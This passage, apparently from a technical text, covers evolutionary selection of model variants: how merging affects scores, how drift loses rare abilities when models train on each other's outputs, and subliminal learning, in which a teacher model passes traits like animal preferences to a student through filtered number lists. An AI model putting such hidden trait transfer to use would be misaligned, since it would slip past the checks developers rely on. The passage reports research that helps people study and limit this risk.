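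Merging too often can also ruin a population. Gilestro ran three lineages for six generations on a 1.5-billion-parameter base, and each lineage learned one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged ended at 0.80. Those that had to merge with another lineage every generation kept up for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Those that instead merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66.

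A more cautious rule allowed a merge only if it scored higher than the unchanged parent. Lineages using this rule initially led those that never merged, 0.68 to 0.60, but both groups finished at 0.80, as did a single model trained on all six skills. Merging brought the skills together sooner without raising the final score, and adding selection between lineages didn't change that. The cause of the collapse remains unclear. It occurred at the same point when two conflicting skills were moved to the beginning or end of the sequence, so the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held may matter more.

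### Inheritance through a model's answers

Variants can also inherit abilities by training on each other's answers, but this is much less reliable than copying weights. In Gilestro's basic model, a child learns from a sample of its parent's output, and anything missing from that sample is lost. If the parent gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, a child trained on 200 samples has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Biologists call this kind of random loss genetic drift. Once every lineage has lost an ability, copying cannot restore it.

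Real data can slow the loss of diversity. When each generation trains on m real examples and a much larger number of model-written ones, the population eventually keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original diversity. One real example per generation keeps two thirds and ten keep 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Preserving rare abilities takes far more real examples. If an ability shows up in one real example in 10,000, then 10,000 real examples per generation have only a 63% chance of including it at all.

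Trained networks depart somewhat from this model but carry the same risk. When each generation of an image generator learned only from the previous generation's pictures, it went from drawing 30 kinds of digit to drawing one within 15 generations. Adding about 10% real images preserved all 30.

Training on the average of several parents doesn't save a rare ability either. Suppose one parent in ten gives a rare answer 1% of the time and the others never do. The average of their outputs gives it 0.1% of the time, so ten samples have about a 1% chance of including it. Picking one parent at random and sampling it ten times gives nearly the same chance, with a 10% chance of picking the right parent and then about a 10% chance of seeing the answer. Having ten parents helps only if the developer can tell which one has the ability and train mainly on its outputs. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin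 made a similar objection to Darwin, that a rare advantage would soon vanish if offspring were an average of their parents.

Training on a model's answers can also pass on traits that nobody selected. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model with a preference for some animal could pass it to another model through lists of numbers. They had the first model continue number sequences, filtered out anything else, and trained a second model on the result. The second model often acquired the preference. They found the effect when both models had the same starting weights, but not when the starting weights were independent.

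A simplified version of their explanation uses the table of slopes J(x) from the discussion of random perturbations. Let the student start with weights θ and the teacher have weights θ + Δ. On any input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction

J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

The component of this movement along Δ is proportional to |J(x)Δ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, tends to make the student more like the teacher overall. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so this isn't guaranteed.

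Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that sharing the teacher's starting weights greatly helps a student pick up the teacher's preference but isn't necessary. They trained many small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models and counted the runs in which the student's preference became stronger than in any comparison run without a biased teacher.

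| How student and teacher were related | Runs above every comparison run | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no meaningful transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The largest rise was in a preference for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

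The effect can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the adapter's size and the prompt. In one setting, a student chose wolves 50.4% of the time with the training prompt and 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

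These studies mainly tested preferences for things like animals, trees and colours, so they don't show that a useful skill can spread through unrelated data. They matter for selection because a developer who trains other variants on the winner's answers may also pass on traits that the score didn't measure. Choosing students with a different starting point from the teacher's should reduce this when they learn from written answers, but may not when they learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Tang and colleagues found that learning from these probabilities also passed preferences between different models, and that students sharing the teacher's starting point didn't consistently pick up more of them.
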